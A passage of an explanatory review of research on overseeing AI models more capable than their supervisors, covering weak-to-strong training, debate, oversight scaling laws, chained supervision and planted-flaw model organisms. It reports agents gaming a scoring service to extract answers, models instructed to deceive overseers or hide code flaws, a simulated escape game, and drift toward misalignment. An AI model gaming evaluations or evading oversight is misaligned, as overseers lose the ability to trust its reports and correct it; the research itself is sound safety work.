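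Several of the methods use the strong model itself to decide which weak labels to trust. One that Wen and colleagues describe compares each example's label with the labels of the examples that the strong model represents most similarly. If most of those labels are different, the example's label is more likely to be wrong. The method combines this check with a few other signals and trains on the best-scoring half of the examples, and it recovered 75% of the gap. A more elaborate method recovered 93%, partly by rewarding the strong model for giving the same verdict on two replies when their order is reversed.

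Comparing neighbours should work well against scattered mistakes, but much worse when the supervisor misjudges a whole class of similar cases, because the neighbours then all have the same wrong label.

The search also depended on true answers. The copies could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that returned a score, and some extracted the answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose or fell. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions prevented such cheating only when the cap was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

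Past the limit, no such service can exist for the target, so a developer would have to use the methods that performed best in earlier searches. The most relevant results are therefore the tests on new tasks and larger models, which were mixed. The best method did nearly as well on maths but only half as well on coding, and one of the leading methods made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

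*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had more success with transfer. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five public tests. The researchers measured the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that the agents closed on each test, then took the geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. This discouraged agents from doing well on one test while neglecting the rest.

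For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one test, the results did not carry over, which supports the 2023 commenter's advice to use many domains.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers addressed. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the safety researchers couldn't refine their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

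Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public tests can measure them, and contrast these faults with problems that are harder to supervise, such as scalable oversight. In its summary of the study, Anthropic adds that such tests are only proxies for real misalignment, and that the researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training. Agents like these might make the successor model behave better on every available test, but someone would still have to judge whether good scores mean the model isn't scheming.

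### Easy labels, or none at all

A developer could also train a model on questions that people can answer and hope that it answers harder ones just as honestly and carefully. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tested how well this works for accuracy. It used models' results to estimate the difficulty of questions from six benchmarks, sorted the questions into ten levels, then trained models on some levels and tested them on others. The training carried over less well the further apart the levels were, in several model families and sizes.

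This is discouraging, because the gap in difficulty between the hardest questions people can label and the model's own work will grow with each new model. However, the study measured difficulty for models, and a question that is hard for people to judge isn't necessarily hard for a model to answer. Also, if the model can already do the work, training may only need to teach it to report what it has found.

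Joshua Clymer relies on something like this distinction in *Training AI to do alignment research*. He suggests grading agents on how they investigate a question, for instance on whether they change their minds appropriately in response to new evidence. Graders would use questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that agents don't learn to flatter them. They would only need to recognize good ways of finding the answers, not know the answers in advance.

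Clymer accepts that developers would have to test this. They could train agents without data from after 2020, then check whether the agents can forecast later events and rediscover important research. But he thinks the plan works only if agents are not seriously misaligned at the start and do not become so as their research gets harder. One commenter objected that a model could probably tell whether it was doing original research or work that people know how to evaluate. Preventing this would require removing so much of the model's knowledge that it might no longer be a useful researcher.

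Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels. A typical method searches for a logically consistent set of true-or-false verdicts in which the model can easily predict each verdict from the others. If the model can clearly distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to maths problems, the verdicts will tend to match that distinction.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests this approach on a task where models are much better than people. Five annotators produced perfectly consistent labels, but only 60% of the labels were right on the test questions. Prompting the model with such labels left much of its ability unused, and so did ordinary commercial training. The test is good evidence that a method without human labels can work above human level. But the researchers could measure the result only because the task had recorded answers that didn't depend on the annotators.

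The same researchers also designed a task to make the method fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't tell the model. The method couldn't discover this preference, because it had nothing to do with the model's idea of a good poem. A developer who wants the model to judge whether a safety report is right has to hope that the model has a clear idea of what makes a report right, and that no other idea stands out more.

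Canavan and colleagues, whose experiments with misleading prompts appeared earlier, tried two ways of making such methods more reliable. They combined unsupervised elicitation with labels from an easy task, and they pooled the predictions of many different predictors. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. They warn that a developer might use such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, and learn of the method's faults only after a catastrophic failure. Before relying on such a method, a developer would want a way to tell, without labels, which idea it had learned.

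### Debate, critique and decomposition

A stronger supervisor could postpone the limit by making good labels possible for harder work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that debate helps people. Participants chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve. A weighted vote among several judges gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

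The improvement is real but starts from a low level, partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. A judge who is right 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, is still a poor source of labels. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Debate also helped AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

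Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer, rather than the proposer alone, improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

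Elasky and colleagues suggest checking both conditions before relying on debate. A developer could check the judge's behaviour past the limit by reading the transcripts, but would need to know the right answers to find out whether the critic is better than the judge. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers don't know whether such a rule would apply to fuzzy work.

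Another approach is to break the work into questions that people can answer. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this works for a safety assessment, because some of the smaller questions will require difficult judgements. For instance, someone would have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the successor. Breaking up the work still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment.

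Recombining the pieces is also difficult. Debate works most naturally on a chain of deductions, where finding one false step is enough to reject the conclusion. The verdict of a safety report depends on many interdependent probabilities, and existing methods do not combine them well.

### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimated how quickly oversight gets harder as the overseen model becomes more capable relative to its overseer. Language models played four games against one another. In the first, a model hid a flaw in a program and an overseer inspected the code. In the second, the overseer judged a debate. The third was Mafia, a party game in which one player has to avoid detection, and the fourth simulated an AI system's attempt to escape from a company.

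The researchers measured general ability with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. They took the ratings from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger model should win about ten comparisons for every one it loses. At that gap, Engels and colleagues estimated the following chances of successful oversight:

| Game | Overseer's chance of success |
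|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

An overseer can win half of the debates by guessing, so even the first figure is barely better than chance. All four figures fall as the overseen model becomes stronger, and they are already the results for a developer who crosses the gap in the best number of steps.

These figures are not forecasts for real supervision, because the researchers told the models to deceive and the games were simple. The most useful finding is probably that the trend depends on the task. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no more successful at misleading a judge. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker much more than the inspector. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their flaws worked, not because they hid them better. A developer could measure these trends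 for its own supervision methods while it still has reliable labels. It would have more reason to trust a method after those labels run out if greater ability helped the supervisor more than the model being supervised.

### Advancing in small steps

People could supervise a far superior model indirectly by checking a model slightly better than themselves, using it to check a slightly better one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this in which each student model supervised the next larger one. It clearly helped on chess, where large gaps between supervisor and student had caused the most trouble. In early experiments, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

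Suppose ten such steps separate a model that people can check from the one they want to use, and every step has to succeed. If errors are independent, steps that are each 99% reliable give

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

for the whole chain, while steps that are 95% reliable give about 60%. So a developer who wants to trust the tenth model needs much stronger evidence for each step than it would need for a single one.

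Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them. In the simplest case that Engels and colleagues consider, the chance of getting through one step is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((g − a) / 400))

where g is the gap in general ability and a is the advantage that the task gives an overseer against an equally capable opponent, both in Elo points. Take a total gap of 400 points. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, the chance of success is 9% in one step and only 6% in two. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage, the chance is 50% in one step, 58% in two and 52% in four. Small steps therefore help only on tasks that favour the overseer, and even there a developer can take too many.

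Bowkis and colleagues object that the errors would not be independent. The agents that do the research share training data, methods and often weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and the people who review their work share human biases. The studies may also share a bad assumption, like the two hundred experiments in the safety report. Errors can also become correlated suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every earlier result that assumed models couldn't do this would become unreliable at once.

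A second check helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first, as with the two judges described earlier, and the loss grows over many steps. Suppose every new model has a serious flaw, and the developer has two checks that each miss it 10% of the time. The chance of catching the flaw in all ten of ten successive models is about 90% if the checks are independent, but only about 35% if they always miss the same flaws. Each check's own test results would look the same in either case, so the developer could tell the difference only by comparing the checks on enough known flaws.

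Correlation between steps can have the opposite effect. If a single misconception decided whether all ten steps succeeded or failed, and each step were 95% reliable, the whole chain would have a 95% chance of success, compared with 60% if the steps were independent. But if the misconception did cause a failure, the chain would fail at the first step, and none of the nine later checks would reveal it.

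Errors also do less damage if later models find and correct them. Clymer imagines a varied population of agents that watch one another for signs of misalignment and fix any problems. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw where there was none, and a 50% chance of removing a flaw it inherits. The chance that the tenth model is flawed is then about 9%, compared with 40% if nobody removes any flaws. This reduction depends on later models recognizing a flaw even though the flawed model helped to train and check them. A commenter on Clymer's post thought that such a group would be too chaotic to keep returning to its original goals.

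*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a small example of how problems can build up. In self-distillation, a model learns to respond as it would have if given an additional cue or instruction. The researchers began with a model that refused harmful requests, trained it on its own safe responses with a harmless cue, and made each resulting model the teacher for the next round. Over several rounds, the models' responses to harmful requests became steadily more misaligned, even though nobody would have objected to the cue or the original responses. This result shows why a developer should compare each new model with the first one as well as with the previous one. The experiment did not test oversight, because no model was checking its successor.

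A developer could test the whole approach on older models, whose work people can now judge. The developer would have each generation check the next without human help, then measure how many flaws reached the last generation and whether the checks failed together. A good result might still not carry over to models more capable than those tested.

### Known flaws and internal evidence

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger recommends building models with deliberate flaws, which researchers call model organisms. Because the researchers plant the flaws themselves, they know the right answer. He expects the strongest evidence that a training method is safe to come from testing it on these models first.

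Hubinger describes one example from an earlier experiment. Researchers gave a model invented documents about an AI system that tries to please its reward model, the program that scores responses during training. The documents listed several behaviours of such a system. When the researchers trained the model to show some of these, it picked up the others too.

Like other planted flaws, these may be easier to find than natural ones, because a flaw that researchers create with a few thousand documents may leave clearer traces than one that develops over long training. Hubinger worries most about models that come to pursue long-term goals because their training rewarded success over long periods. He thinks researchers can only now begin to build good examples of these. A developer would therefore want to know whether methods that find planted flaws also find natural ones in current models, where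 people can still confirm the findings.

Hubinger also hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will still work when people can't judge the model's behaviour. A more capable model can behave better during a test, but it isn't clear that it would be any better at not thinking about being tested. If it is no better at this, evidence from inside the model might not become less reliable as models improve, though evidence from behaviour probably will.

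Someone has to establish what an internal signal means. In Canavan and colleagues' experiments, several methods that work by finding a pattern in a model's internal activity tracked political leaning instead of truth. The researchers noticed because they had labels for both. Once reliable labels run out, a developer might find a signal that looks like honesty and have no way to tell whether it tracks honesty or the model's representation of what people believe.

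Researchers could get some of the missing labels by deliberately putting flaws into models. Hubinger suggests building models that are misaligned in ways only interpretability tools can detect, and using them to improve those tools. If a tool found many kinds of deliberate flaw in several generations of models, with no sign of getting worse, researchers could reasonably give its results some weight after reliable labels run out. The tool would be much less convincing if they had to adjust it for each new model, because they would be using labels to adjust it.

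### Whether a human-level researcher is enough

Leike thinks that people may never have to supervise a vastly superhuman model themselves. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that developers only need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, so could a model at their level. People could check that model directly because they could read and understand its research. On this view, reliable labels are only needed until models are about as good as the best alignment researchers.

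He acknowledges that some parts of research may remain hard to evaluate, such as deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. He suggests letting models try many ideas, keeping the interesting results, and asking models to replicate the most important ones many times. He also says these decisions take only a small part of his team's time. Even if people kept making them, automating the rest would allow much more research.

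Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that people can understand a piece of research and still fail to notice that it is wrong. Their argument doesn't assume a superhuman or deceptive model. Training on human approval tends to hide mistakes from reviewers, and agents can produce so much work that reviewers have to rush. Agents may also begin to invent their own measures of alignment, and a mistake in one would affect all the research that relies on it. Replication would catch careless errors and lucky results, but copies of the same model could all repeat a mistake in the experiment's basic assumptions.

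In a comment on Leike's post, a reader argued that research requires judgement throughout, not just in a separate stage that people can check on its own. Even when a model writes ordinary research code, it makes dozens of small choices about what to measure, what to plot and which patterns to mention. People couldn't realistically check them all.

Hubinger supports automating alignment research but doesn't think it lets people put off the hard problems. Automation will be gradual, so people will probably still be doing much of the work when those problems arrive. Making the automated researcher trustworthy may itself require solving some of them. People who haven't studied the problems would also struggle to give the model good feedback, and competition between companies may leave little time.

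Clymer would compare the automated researcher with the people it replaces. He argues that if it is as good as they are and tries as honestly to do the work, a developer is no worse off than if people had done the research. This is a fair standard, since human alignment research also contains unnoticed errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has such errors, but expect more to remain in AI research after review, because AI mistakes are less familiar, more correlated and better hidden by training.

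Much of this disagreement is about how many serious errors remain in human and AI research of similar quality after the same review, which researchers could measure. Bowkis and colleagues propose a trial in which one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with the help of other agents. This would provide part of the answer by showing which kinds of error escape which kinds of review. To cover errors that nobody planted, researchers could use recently finished research, as described earlier, and compare the conclusions that reviewers accepted with the published results. Doing the same for human teams who hadn't seen those results would test Clymer's comparison directly.
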